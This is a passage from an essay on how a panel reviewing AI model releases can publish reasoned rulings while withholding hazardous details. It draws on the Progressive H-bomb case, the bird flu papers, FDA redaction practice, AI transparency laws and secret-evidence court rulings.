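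If a ruling names the laboratory that ran the tests, the contractor that stores the results or the panel's reviewers, a misuser learns whom to approach for the secret. A specialist's name may also reveal the subject if that person is known for work on one organism. The description "an independent laboratory with experience of this kind of testing" gives readers some reason to trust the work without identifying the laboratory.

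Finally, a harmless sentence can become dangerous when combined with public facts. In the 1979 hydrogen bomb case discussed below, the US government argued that it could censor even public information once someone had drawn it together. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) connects this argument to the doctrine that information about nuclear weapons is secret from birth, whoever thinks of it. That is an alarming power for a government to claim over its citizens' writing, but a panel should take the risk of combination seriously in its own writing. Robert Warren (1979), the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, recalled that the scientist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph. Similarly, a ruling that gives the month of a test and the testers' speciality may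 identify the weapon if a laboratory's newsletter mentions a visit that month. The panel has to find the fact that makes the weapon identifiable and make it less precise, perhaps by giving the year instead of the month. It should also ask what the applicant plans to publish.

### One flaw at five levels of detail

An invented example shows how the balance changes as a ruling becomes more specific. The Pell lock is an electronic lock for garden sheds. A consumer safety panel requires such locks to resist an untrained person without tools for ten minutes. Its testers find that the Pell lock opens when someone plays a short tune, a test feature the factory forgot to remove. The panel refuses to certify the lock and could explain the refusal in any of these ways.

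| Level | Wording of the ruling | What the public gains | What a burglar gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | "The Pell lock is unsafe." | A warning, but no means of judging it | Very little, since the lock might be unsafe because it catches fire |
| **Reason** | "The lock fails the ten-minute standard. An untrained person can open it without tools, and owners cannot repair the fault." | Owners know to replace the lock, and critics know what to dispute | The knowledge that there is an easy way in |
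| **Direction** | "The fault is in how the lock responds to sound." | Other manufacturers know what to check, but owners gain almost nothing | A much shorter search |
| **Mechanism** | "The lock opens to a three-note tune left over from factory testing." | Engineers learn from the mistake | A few evenings of trying tunes |
| **Method** | "Play G, E and C for one second each, with a phone held against the keypad." | Anyone can check the panel's finding | Immediate entry |

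Once the panel has given its reason, a shed owner deciding whether to keep the lock gains little from further detail, while a burglar learns more with each step from the direction onwards. The reason also helps the burglar a little, but the panel has to accept this, because without a reason the ruling would be a bare announcement. Extra detail at the same level can also be harmful. If the panel added that its testers needed only four seconds, it would encourage burglars without changing what any owner should do.

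The answer is less clear for other readers. Rival manufacturers could use the direction. The Pell company needs the method to stop making faulty locks, and so does an outsider who suspects the panel of incompetence. In this example these readers are few and easy to find, so the panel can tell them privately. If they were numerous and scattered across many countries, the panel would face a much harder choice.

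### The test of added help

To decide whether a sentence is safe to publish, the panel has to ask what the reader can already find and how much effort the sentence would save them. This applies the question of marginal risk to a sentence instead of a model.

Information that is already public can still help a misuser, though panels are often tempted to stop once they find that it is public. In Warren's case, the magazine argued that its article contained only facts available to any diligent seeker. He replied that the author had still needed the skill to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and to ask the right questions or guess correctly. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the weapon required a large industry and talented scientists. But he thought it might let a medium-sized country move faster, by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".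 A sentence can therefore help a misuser by reducing the time spent searching, the skill needed to choose between sources, or the number of failed attempts.

A panel can roughly estimate by experiment how much a sentence would help a misuser. It can ask a capable person from outside the field to look for the information for a fixed time, using search engines and any publicly available AI models, then show them the draft sentence and see how much further they get. The panel should run the experiment under supervision, because a successful search produces a hazardous document.

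Without such a check, experts may overestimate or underestimate how much a sentence would help a misuser. They may underestimate it because an idea seems obvious once they know it. Warren gives an example from the late 1930s, when a French team of physicists left an important consideration out of an equation. The consideration looks elementary in hindsight, but no nuclear physicist noticed the omission for about a year. A specialist screening a ruling could easily approve a sentence that would have saved those physicists a year. Specialists also know which published papers are reliable, so they may forget that a beginner would have to find out.

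The same knowledge can make experts overestimate how much a sentence would help a misuser. Someone who knows a secret may recognise it in a vague phrase that would mean nothing to anyone else. Experts who deal in information may also underestimate the importance of the equipment, money and practical skill that a misuser would still lack. Official rules can make this worse. The Department of Energy's reviewers wanted the physicist Ken Ford to cut about a tenth of his history of the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein, who had helped Ford find public sources, saw nothing in it that seemed to him still secret. The reviewers had to follow their classification guide, even for material published in a book twenty years earlier. Ford refused to make the cuts, and the dispute brought his book publicity it would not otherwise have had.

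It isn't clear from these cases which mistake is more common, so a panel can't correct for it by always withholding a little more or a little less than its experts advise. It does better to ask the experts for their reasoning, because someone else can check claims like "anyone could find this" and "this would be very dangerous."

### The bird flu papers

The US biosecurity advisory board had to make such a judgement in 2011 about two papers on how bird flu might come to spread between mammals. The papers came from the Wisconsin and Dutch laboratories whose later projects went through P3CO review. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, reprinted from *Nature*, reports that the manuscripts began to reach board members on 12 October, and that over the next five and a half weeks the members exchanged hundreds of emails and held more than 24 hours of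 conference calls. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials.

The board had never recommended a restriction before. One member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, was at first very uncomfortable with redaction. He changed his mind because the evidence convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat.

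The government announced the advice on 20 December, and on 31 January 2012 the board's members published their reasons in *Science*. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints them with the other official statements. The members had agreed unanimously to limit the details sharply, because they judged that the harm from full publication would exceed the benefits. They explained that a person, organisation or government might use the details to make a similar virus, but that the general conclusion was still worth publishing as a warning that would help countries to prepare. Their explanation is roughly at the level of the "reason" in the lock example, and the members told the public far more than HHS later did about any P3CO decision. But they did not discuss how much of the method a capable reader could already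 find elsewhere.

A panel convened by the World Health Organization took up that question in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Its 22 participants read the full and redacted papers under tight security. Some pointed out that the methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could fairly easily work out what the board wanted removed. The participants also saw no practical way to keep the details confidential while getting them quickly to the many laboratories that needed them. They agreed that redaction was not viable for these papers and preferred full publication, once officials had prepared the public and reviewed the safety and security questions.

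The point about guessing is a good one, but it applies mainly to experts. Redaction will not stop an expert who can fill in the gaps, and publication will not help them much either. Someone less skilled might still have gained a great deal from the full papers. The practical objection seems stronger, because the board's plan depended on sharing the method privately with everyone who had a good use for it, and those people worked in health agencies and laboratories around the world.

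The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It questioned the researchers and received unpublished data on the disease and a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing the Wisconsin paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the Dutch one after some scientific clarifications. The majority found that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the virus. The minority thought that the Dutch paper would enable misuse and was unlikely to bring benefits soon. Collins, NIH's director, announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary accepted the advice.

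To its credit, the board published both sides' reasons, but it did not fully explain the reversal in its findings. Collins had told the members that export controls and other countries' freedom of information laws made it impossible to set up a system of selective access quickly. According to *Nature*'s feature, this left them a choice between publishing in full and not publishing at all. The board urged the government in its findings to build such a system, but didn't explain that the lack of one had limited the members' options. Several members, including the acting chair, Paul Keim, still thought controlled access would have been better. Someone who read only the findings might conclude that the majority had simply become less worried.

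The standard also seems to have changed. In January the members weighed harm against benefit, but in March they started from strong support for open publication, with exceptions for direct, near-term misuse and for risks that no benefit could justify. The facts, the standard and the available options may all have changed here, and a panel that reverses itself should state which of them did.

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, thought the March meeting had been unfair. On 12 April he wrote to the board's director at NIH that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports his complaints that the experts were mostly flu researchers with an interest in the result, that the organisers had not invited the disinterested scientists he had suggested,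 and that nobody from the front line of flu surveillance was there to explain whether the data would help. He also called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had attended. The director disagreed with these criticisms.

Osterholm's criticism doesn't show that the majority was wrong. The researchers had cleared up misunderstandings about how dangerous their results were, and nobody else could have done that as well. But people who use a method every day are likely to think that publishing it adds little, and they may gain from its publication. The board needed to hear from the researchers, but it also needed someone with no stake in the papers to estimate how much publication would help a misuser.

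In his letter, Osterholm mentioned an unpublished further result from the Dutch laboratory to argue that the board would soon face the same problem again. He had written for colleagues, but someone leaked the letter and the press reported that passage. A panel should therefore screen its dissents and internal complaints for hazardous details as carefully as it screens the ruling.

### How officials helped to confirm the hydrogen bomb secret

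The biosecurity board could explain its advice without revealing the methods, but officials in *United States v. Progressive* could hardly explain their objection without revealing sensitive information. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training and no security clearance, had written an article for *The Progressive* magazine in which he claimed to explain how the hydrogen bomb worked. He wanted to show that official secrecy was an illusion. In February 1979 the editors sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to verify the technical accuracy.

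An official who answered that question would confirm the secret. The department more or less answered it by telling the editors that the article contained secret weapons data and offering to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government went to court.

Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day. On 26 March he suggested mediation, without success, and then issued a preliminary injunction. He accepted that US courts almost never stop a publication in advance. But he reasoned that although wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, a later court could correct that mistake. Wrongly ruling against the government might help cause a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse. He also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

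His last point is persuasive for most of the debate, which didn't require the technical details. It is weaker against Morland's argument, because Morland was trying to prove that an outsider could discover the secret, and the details were his evidence. A trusted reviewer could have checked the article and reported that Morland had succeeded, but that report would have confirmed the secret.

The comparison of mistakes also has a weakness, because it favours secrecy whenever the feared disaster is large enough, however small the chance that publication would cause it. Warren did try to estimate how much extra help publication would give, but he had to rely on written statements by experts who flatly disagreed. He declined to appoint a panel of his own because he thought it would only produce more opinions.

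To justify the injunction, Warren had to explain in public why the article was dangerous. He found that it gave a "more comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" account than anything yet published, and that no correct description of the American design was publicly available. Anyone who later obtained the article would know from the court's findings that it was worth studying. Government witnesses had already made a similar mistake. In April scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the witnesses' public filings, taken together, had given away the central design idea. The historian Benjamin Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, lists as one puzzle of the case whether the government had leaked the secret by trying to suppress it.

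The injunction lasted about six months. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Chuck Hansen, an amateur researcher who had worked out a design from public sources. The government then abandoned the case as pointless, and it was dismissed on 1 October (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine printed Morland's article in November. No higher court decided whether Warren was right. Wellerstein thinks the government was looking for a way to drop the case before it lost, and notes that Morland's account became the standard one, apparently because people took the lawsuit as evidence that it was accurate.

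More careful wording would have helped Warren only a little. He could have left out the word "accurate", but to stop the publication he had to find that it would do serious harm, and an inaccurate article would have done much less. The legal standard therefore pushed him towards confirming the secret. A release panel that writes its own rules could avoid this problem by forbidding applicants to publish any account of how testers got past a model's safeguards, whether or not the account is correct. It could then enforce the rule without revealing whether a particular account was true.

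## Redacting a document so that its reasoning survives

After screening a draft, a panel knows which sentences would help someone misuse the technology, but it still needs a ruling that makes sense without them. Officials often finish an internal report, black out the sensitive passages and publish the rest. A panel can instead write the argument it means to publish first, then add as much evidence as is safe. This takes more thought, but it keeps the panel's reasons in the published ruling.

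### Writing the argument first

An internal report mixes its conclusions with its evidence, because everyone who reads it is cleared to see both. In the imaginary refusal, the testers might have written in one sentence that volunteers with the model got past a named difficulty in a certain number of days, that nobody without it did, and that the model therefore fails the standard. An official redacting the report will remove the difficulty and the number of days. Deleting the whole sentence is quicker than rewriting it, so the conclusion may disappear along with the details.

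To redact for argument, a panel could work in this order:

1. Write down the standard, each finding, and how the findings lead to the outcome, in words the panel is willing to publish.
2. Give this text alone to someone who has not seen the evidence, and ask whether the outcome follows. If it doesn't, a reason is missing, and the panel has to find a safe way to state it.
3. Add the evidence for each finding, leaving out the details that the screening marked.
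4. Label each gap with the kind of material removed, roughly how much there was, and the ground for removing it.

For the imaginary refusal, the result might look like this.

| Part of the argument | Public text | Label on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | "The panel refuses any release that would give untrained people working help with a weapon capable of mass casualties." | None |
| **Finding** | "In a controlled trial, untrained volunteers completed tasks with the model that a comparison group with a search engine could not." | "Tasks and results, about six pages, withheld because they would help someone misuse the technology" |
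| **Alternatives** | "The developer's safeguards do not solve the problem, because anyone who holds the weights can remove them." | "Tests of the safeguards, about two pages, withheld for the same reason" |
| **Outcome** | "The panel therefore refuses permission to publish the weights." | None |

Readers of this version can dispute every step. They might think the standard too strict, one trial too little evidence, or the safeguards better than the panel believes. They cannot check the trial, but they know that the panel withheld six pages about it and why. Where the panel has to remove a whole passage, it can substitute a gist, as some courts do with secret evidence.

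A black bar exactly as long as the word it hides lets a reader try likely names until one fits, so the panel should label a short gap with only an approximate size. Each label should also give the reason for the redaction, so that readers can tell how much of the missing text was dangerous and how much was only commercially sensitive.

A weakness of writing the argument first is that people writing for the public can leave out an awkward result without anyone noticing, whereas blacking out a finished report leaves visible marks. The panel should therefore also write and keep a full report, and label each omission in the public version as it would mark a redaction. If any of the withheld evidence favoured the applicant, the panel should say so in the ruling.

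### Briefing papers at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has long published redacted versions of documents that contain secrets. Before some decisions, it asks a committee of experts for advice. The members receive briefing papers, usually from both FDA staff and the company. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the public must be able to see what the committee sees, except for information exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. The most important exemption here, Exemption 4, covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Another protects personal privacy.

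Companies gain time by writing for publication from the start. Under FDA's guidance to companies, *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), a company whose paper needs no redaction can submit it 22 business days before the meeting. A company that wants to withhold something should submit both a complete and a redacted version 42 business days before. Submitting 20 business days earlier is a real disadvantage, because the company has to write its paper before anyone is sure which questions the meeting will raise.

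The company should put the secret material in a separate part of the paper or mark it clearly. In the redacted version, it should show exactly how much is missing, with a note such as "two paragraphs have been deleted", and give detailed reasons why each passage is exempt. The FDA's staff have about a week to agree or object, and the two sides can argue for another week before the agency decides. If the company still disagrees, it can go to court, and the FDA will not release the disputed passage until the court decides.

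The FDA also explains in advance what it will usually publish. This includes summaries of the data on safety and effectiveness, reports of side effects, trial protocols and statistical analyses. It usually withholds raw data, manufacturing processes, suppliers' names and formula details that are not on the label. Readers therefore get a summary of the evidence the experts will use to judge the drug, and lose mainly what would help a competitor make it. Some of the published material might have been confidential earlier in the drug's development, but the FDA releases it at this stage if it is relevant to the committee's questions. A release panel could follow the same principle by trying hardest to find publishable wording for the findings that decided the case.

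The committee's members read the complete papers but may not discuss exempt information in the open part of the meeting. At least two business days before the discussion, the FDA posts its own paper and the company's at the same time, with a notice that it does not necessarily agree with the company. The public can therefore compare the two accounts from the start.

If the FDA refuses to redact a passage, the company may remove it from the paper, so the committee may never read it. A release panel should not copy this part of the procedure. If the panel decides that the public may see a test result, the developer should not be able to withdraw that result from the panel.

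### When only the applicant explains a refusal

For a long time the FDA was less open about its refusals. When it cannot approve an application in its present form, it sends the company a "complete response letter", which lists the problems with the application. It did not usually publish these letters while the application was pending, so the public had to rely on the company's account of them.

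Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared the unpublished letters with the companies' announcements in a 2015 study in the *BMJ*. The FDA cited the study when it began publishing letters in 2025. According to the agency, companies announcing that they had failed to win approval left out 85% of its concerns about safety and effectiveness, and when it wanted a new clinical trial, they did not disclose this about 40% of the time.

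Companies disclosed even less about refusals at an earlier stage, when the FDA declines to accept an application for full review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that companies had publicly disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters, and only 35 (about 5%) of the 644 reasons in the 103 letters. Most of the reasons were substantial, since 544 concerned scientific deficiencies.

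These figures don't show that the companies lied. Some of the agency's concerns were probably minor, and counting them all equally may make the omissions look worse than they were. The omissions about new trials are harder to excuse, because a new trial can take years, and both investors and patients would want to know about it. FDA staff carried out both studies, and outsiders could hardly have done so while the letters were secret.

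A release panel that gives no reasons should expect something similar. A developer whose model it refused on weapons grounds could announce that the panel had asked for more documentation. The panel would then have to leave the claim uncorrected or correct it in a hurry, and a hurried correction could easily confirm a detail the panel meant to withhold. If the panel has already published a careful ruling, it can refer journalists to that.

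### The rejection letters since 2025

In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters into a public database. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all of them concerned products the agency had later approved, and that it had already published most of them among the approval documents for each drug. The database made the letters easier to find but revealed little new information. A company has less to fear from an old rejection letter once its drug is on sale.

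The FDA went further on 4 September 2025, when it released 89 previously unpublished letters. They dated from 2024 onwards, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA to publish in real time all Complete Response Letters*. The FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly, naming the companies but removing trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal details.

Unlike the briefing papers, these letters are finished documents that the FDA wrote for the companies and redacted afterwards. *FDA Publishes 200+ Complete Response Letters in Historic Transparency Shift*, in the newsletter of the consultancy The FDA Group, noted that some redactions in the first batch covered several paragraphs and that the FDA's announcement did not explain how the agency had chosen what to redact. A reader cannot tell whether the blacked-out paragraphs describe a factory process or a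 safety problem that would embarrass the company. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter for patients, suggested that the agency could change its regulations so that less information counted as confidential.

Drug companies had the opposite complaint. A law firm acting for an unnamed company petitioned the FDA to involve companies more in the process and to redact everything confidential. The agency suspended the policy in April 2026. In June the lawyer Eva Temkin told an industry meeting that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violated the FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to *Expert*, a publication of RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

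The FDA posted 14 more letters on 10 July, days after confirming the pause. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) also describes the agency's attempts to strengthen the policy's legal basis. The FDA has proposed a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, asked Congress for explicit power to release the letters' contents. But *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported on 12 November that the releases seemed to have stopped again.

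This dispute is partly about what the law allows, so it doesn't prove that redacting a finished document is the worse method. Still, the procedure for briefing papers deals with several of the complaints, because companies know before they write that the public will read their papers, know roughly what the FDA will withhold, and have a fixed time to object. The FDA could get some of the same benefits by writing each rejection letter in two parts, a public list of deficiencies and a confidential attachment.

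Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, an October 2026 column by Josh Morrison of the campaign group 1Day Sooner, considers whether AI could make the redactions faster and more consistent. That seems promising for suppliers' names and formulas. It would be riskier for a ruling on weapons, because a sentence may be dangerous only in combination with another document, and every extra system that handles the text could leak it.

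### Why trade secrets are easier to redact

A release panel can borrow the FDA's procedures more easily than its judgments about what to redact. Most of the FDA's redactions protect trade secrets, and the FDA does not usually reject a drug because of how a factory makes it. Trade secrets and reasons for rejection can overlap, since 125 of the 644 reasons that Chahal and colleagues counted concerned the quality of the drug. But a competitor can seldom learn how to make a drug from a summary of its failed trial. When a panel refuses a model because it helps people make weapons, the dangerous information is nearly always part of the evidence for the refusal.

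A company also knows its own secrets, will point them out, and can go to court if the agency ignores it. The people a weapon might kill have no one to do this for them, and the developer may want to publish the test results so that it can dispute them. A panel's mistakes are also more serious, because revealing a method may help someone kill people, whereas a formula the FDA reveals by accident may lose a company sales to a rival.

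The FDA generally treats a summary of safety data as publishable unless the company shows that releasing it is likely to cause substantial competitive harm. A panel can apply the same presumption to its standard and its general reasons, but it should check its test results sentence by sentence before publishing any of them.

### What the law lets AI developers remove

AI developers already have redaction rules for the safety documents they publish about their own models. California's SB 53, which came into force on 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments.

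The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

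New York's RAISE Act contains almost the same clause (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. In early December 2026, developers could register with the state but did not yet have to follow the redaction rules. An Illinois law also starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Congress might still override the states. Stan reported in September that a draft by Senate negotiators would do so (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

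The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code or by other methods. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), these companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where that is necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks. They may remove material to keep their safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information.

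The two state laws require something close to the labels described above, but they don't require the developer to state the size of each redaction. They also let the developer decide how much it can safely reveal about each one. Some of that discretion is unavoidable, because a label can itself reveal some of what was redacted, but it means that someone other than the developer needs to see the full text.

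Neither redaction clause gives an official the right to read the unredacted text. An earlier version of the New York law would have let the state's attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final version only requires the developer to keep the full text, though the state's new AI office may consider requiring developers to send in their frameworks. Keeping it is still useful because investigators could compare it with the published version after an accident. Developers can also voluntarily show the full text to outsiders, as Anthropic did when the evaluation group METR judged its redactions.

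A larger weakness of such rules is that the developer has to publish only summaries of its risk assessments, so it can write a vague summary that needs no redactions and therefore no labels. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may deter the worst omissions, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A release panel that writes its own rules can do better by requiring a label for every important finding that the public version leaves out, whether or not it was redacted.

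### How redactions fail

Even a well-labelled redaction is useless if a reader can undo it. The simplest mistake is to leave the withheld text in the file. A black rectangle over a sentence may hide it on the screen but leave the words underneath, where anyone can copy them. Files can also contain comments, deleted passages and earlier drafts, and a chart may carry the spreadsheet behind it. A panel can avoid most of this by building the public ruling in a new file that has never contained the withheld text, which is easy if it wrote the public argument separately. Someone should then extract all the text from the finished file and search it for the withheld words.

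Redaction also fails when copies are inconsistent. One official may remove a name from the ruling while another leaves it in the press summary, a table or a translation. If two versions have different gaps, a reader can use each one to fill the gaps in the other. Most of the letters in the FDA's first batch, for example, were already public elsewhere, so anyone redacting them again would have had to match the earlier deletions exactly.

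To prevent this, a panel can keep one list of everything it has withheld and check every document against it. The list is as sensitive as the withheld material and needs the same protection. The FDA's procedure for briefing papers also helps. The agency settles the redactions in the company's paper, lets the company check the agency's own paper, and then posts both.

Readers can sometimes calculate a withheld number from the published ones. Suppose a panel scores a model from 0 to 100 on five kinds of danger, weights them equally, and reports an average of 62. It publishes four of the scores, 70, 55, 60 and 50, and withholds the fifth. All five must add up to 5 × 62 = 310, and the four published scores add up to 235, so the withheld score is 310 − 235 = 75, the highest of the five.

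Rounding the average hardly helps. If the scores are whole numbers and their average rounds to 62, the total lies between 308 and 312, so the hidden score lies between 73 and 77. Deleting the average may not be enough either. If the panel has a published rule that it refuses a model only if its average is above 60, then a refusal shows that the total is above 300, and the hidden score must be above 65.

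Bands work better, provided the panel uses them for every figure. Suppose it calls scores from 40 to 59 "moderate" and scores from 60 to 79 "high", and also calls an average "high" if it is at least 60 but below 80. It would then publish two high scores, two moderate scores and a high average. Those four scores could total up to 276 (79 + 79 + 59 + 59), and all five must total at least 300, so a reader could work out only that the hidden score was at least 24. If the panel used a band for the average but gave the four scores exactly, the reader would know that the hidden score was at least 65.

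If the panel publishes bands instead of exact scores, critics can no longer recalculate the average or tell how close the decision was. The panel can reduce this loss by publishing its scoring method and having an outsider check the exact figures. It also has to compare each ruling with earlier ones. If it publishes a total for four tests in March and a total for the same four plus a secret one in June, anyone can work out the secret score by subtraction. The panel should decide which scores to withhold before it knows the results, because if it withholds only high scores, readers can infer that a missing score is high.

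## Writing an open ruling with a closed annex

A panel still needs the material it removes from a public ruling. The applicant may dispute the decision, a later panel may want to repeat the tests, and investigators will ask what the panel knew if there is an accident. The panel can keep this material by writing an open ruling that stands on its own and a closed annex with the evidence that only authorised readers may see. Each item in the annex should refer to the finding it supports.

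### What may go in the annex

A simple drafting rule is that every conclusion and every decisive ground must appear in the open part. The annex may support those grounds but not add to them. A ground is decisive if the panel would have reached a different outcome without it.

Suppose the panel in the imaginary refusal was evenly split over the volunteers' results until it learned that the developer had concealed an earlier test that went badly. If the panel describes the concealment only in the annex, every sentence of the open ruling may be true, but together they won't explain the vote. Adding one sentence would fix this: "The developer did not tell the panel about an earlier test with unfavourable results." The details of that test and how the panel found out about it can stay in the annex.

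A reader who has seen only the open text would not catch this mistake, because the published grounds might seem sufficient. The panel also needs a reader who is allowed to see everything. This person lists each reason in the annex for or against the outcome and looks for a sentence in the open part that states it. The members then confirm that they would have voted the same way on the open grounds alone. If a member can't confirm this, the open part needs a gist of the missing ground.

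Even a gist can reveal too much, for example if nobody outside the panel knows that a kind of danger exists. The panel could then rest its decision on a different ground, if that ground is strong enough by itself. Otherwise it should say in the open part that it has withheld a decisive ground, and ask an outside reviewer to check that ground.

### Secret law at the surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorises surveillance by intelligence agencies. Its opinions describe secret operations, but some also interpret the law, and an agency could follow an interpretation hidden from the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* describes the concern that the government was relying on "secret law". It also gives the opposing argument, that a duty to publish could override the president's decisions about what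 to classify.

The court acknowledged in 2007 that it had issued legally significant decisions that remained classified. In 2010 intelligence and justice officials set out to declassify them, but they had released none by the time the Federation of American Scientists published *Surveillance Court Orders Prove Hard to Declassify*. A senior intelligence official said they had tried, but that removing the sensitive details left no intelligible text of any consequence.

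In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the court had approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress responded in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. Section 402 of the act, titled *Declassification of significant decisions, orders, and opinions* in the U.S. Code, covers every opinion of the court that contains a significant interpretation of the law. The director of national intelligence, in consultation with the attorney general, must review each one for declassification and publish it "to the greatest extent practicable", with redactions if necessary. The review may take no more than 180 days.

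The director can waive publication to protect national security. The attorney general must then prepare an unclassified summary of the legal interpretation for the public, with as much of the context as security allows. The summary must state that it is not part of the court's opinion.

Under Section 402, therefore, an operation may stay secret, but the public should learn what the court thinks the law permits. A release panel has even less reason to hide how it reads its own standard, since "substantial help means help that an untrained person could not get elsewhere" contains nothing dangerous. The official's complaint is also a reason to separate law from facts while writing. If the judge had given the interpretation its own paragraphs, officials would have had something to publish.

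### The essence of the grounds

The European Union's highest court required more in *Case C-300/11 ZZ v Secretary of State* (2013). ZZ, a man with French and Algerian nationality, had lived lawfully in the United Kingdom from 1990 to 2005 and had eight children with his British wife. In August 2005, while he was abroad, the home secretary withdrew his right to live in Britain, judging his presence "not conducive to the public good". When he returned in September 2006, officials refused him entry.

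ZZ appealed to a British tribunal for immigration cases involving national security. The tribunal dismissed the appeal and wrote two judgments, a closed one with full grounds and an open one with a summary. ZZ received only the open one, in which the tribunal stated that he was a threat to public security but did not give its reasons. This had the form of a ruling with an annex, but it broke the drafting rule because the decisive grounds were in the closed part.

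In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a state may withhold the full grounds for a decision, and the evidence for them, so far as security strictly requires. The person affected must still be told the essence of the grounds. A national court must also be able to examine all the grounds and evidence itself, as the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* notes. If that court finds the secrecy unjustified and the authorities still refuse to disclose something, it must judge the decision on the disclosed material alone.

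When the case returned to Britain, the Court of Appeal explained how this treats grounds and evidence differently. *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014), a summary from the Inner Temple Library, reports that officials may consider the evidence's confidentiality when deciding how to inform the person, but it cannot justify withholding the essence. In an invented case, the essence might be that a man had raised money for a violent group, while the name of the informant who reported it would be evidence.

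The judges didn't define how much detail counts as the essence, and "links to extremism" would give a man almost nothing he could answer. A useful gist must be specific enough for an innocent person to deny with facts. The judgment doesn't require publication, because ZZ's right was to be told the essence himself, as the person affected. Judging the Charter, a guide to European rights cases, suggests that the judgment's reasoning should apply well beyond deportation. A release panel could adopt the same minimum for applicants and then publish it.

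### Deciding without the secret evidence

The US Supreme Court avoided the problem in January 2025 by leaving out the classified evidence. Congress had passed a law that would effectively ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company gave up control. The government defended the law by arguing that China could collect the personal data of 170 million American users and could also secretly manipulate what they saw. It supported its case partly with classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not read.

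In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law on the data argument and stated in a footnote that its holding and analysis rested on the public record, "without reference to the classified evidence". Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, was pleased about this. He wrote that the Court had "no business considering the government's secret evidence here" and that bringing such evidence into court raised "obvious constitutional concerns", because people should normally see the evidence against them and have a chance to show that it is untrue. He allowed that there might be a way to use classified evidence that preserved this chance, and suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules might look for one.

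The Court also had to consider whether the data argument was only the more presentable of the two. TikTok claimed that Congress would not have passed the law without the worry about manipulation. The justices replied that the House committee's report had focused overwhelmingly on data collection, and that no legislator seemed to have disputed that risk. They concluded that Congress would have passed the law for this reason alone. A panel that rests a decision on its most publishable ground should ask whether it would have refused the model on that ground alone, because otherwise the published reason is a pretext.

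Because the Court relied on the public record, its reasons were rather thin. In the ABA Journal, the law professor Erwin Chemerinsky complained that it had not discussed what information China could obtain or how China could use it to harm national security. This is a little unfair, since the justices mentioned users' contacts, locations and private messages, and the possibility of blackmail and espionage. But they took those possible uses from an executive order describing the government's fears, and they accepted that China might not yet have used TikTok in this way.

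The Court could uphold the law on that basis because it gives substantial deference to Congress's predictions. A release panel usually has no legislature to defer to, so it has to decide for itself whether a model is dangerous, and the best evidence may be a test it can't publish. The TikTok ruling is therefore a good example to follow when public evidence is enough, but other cases still need an annex.

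### A licence for laser enrichment

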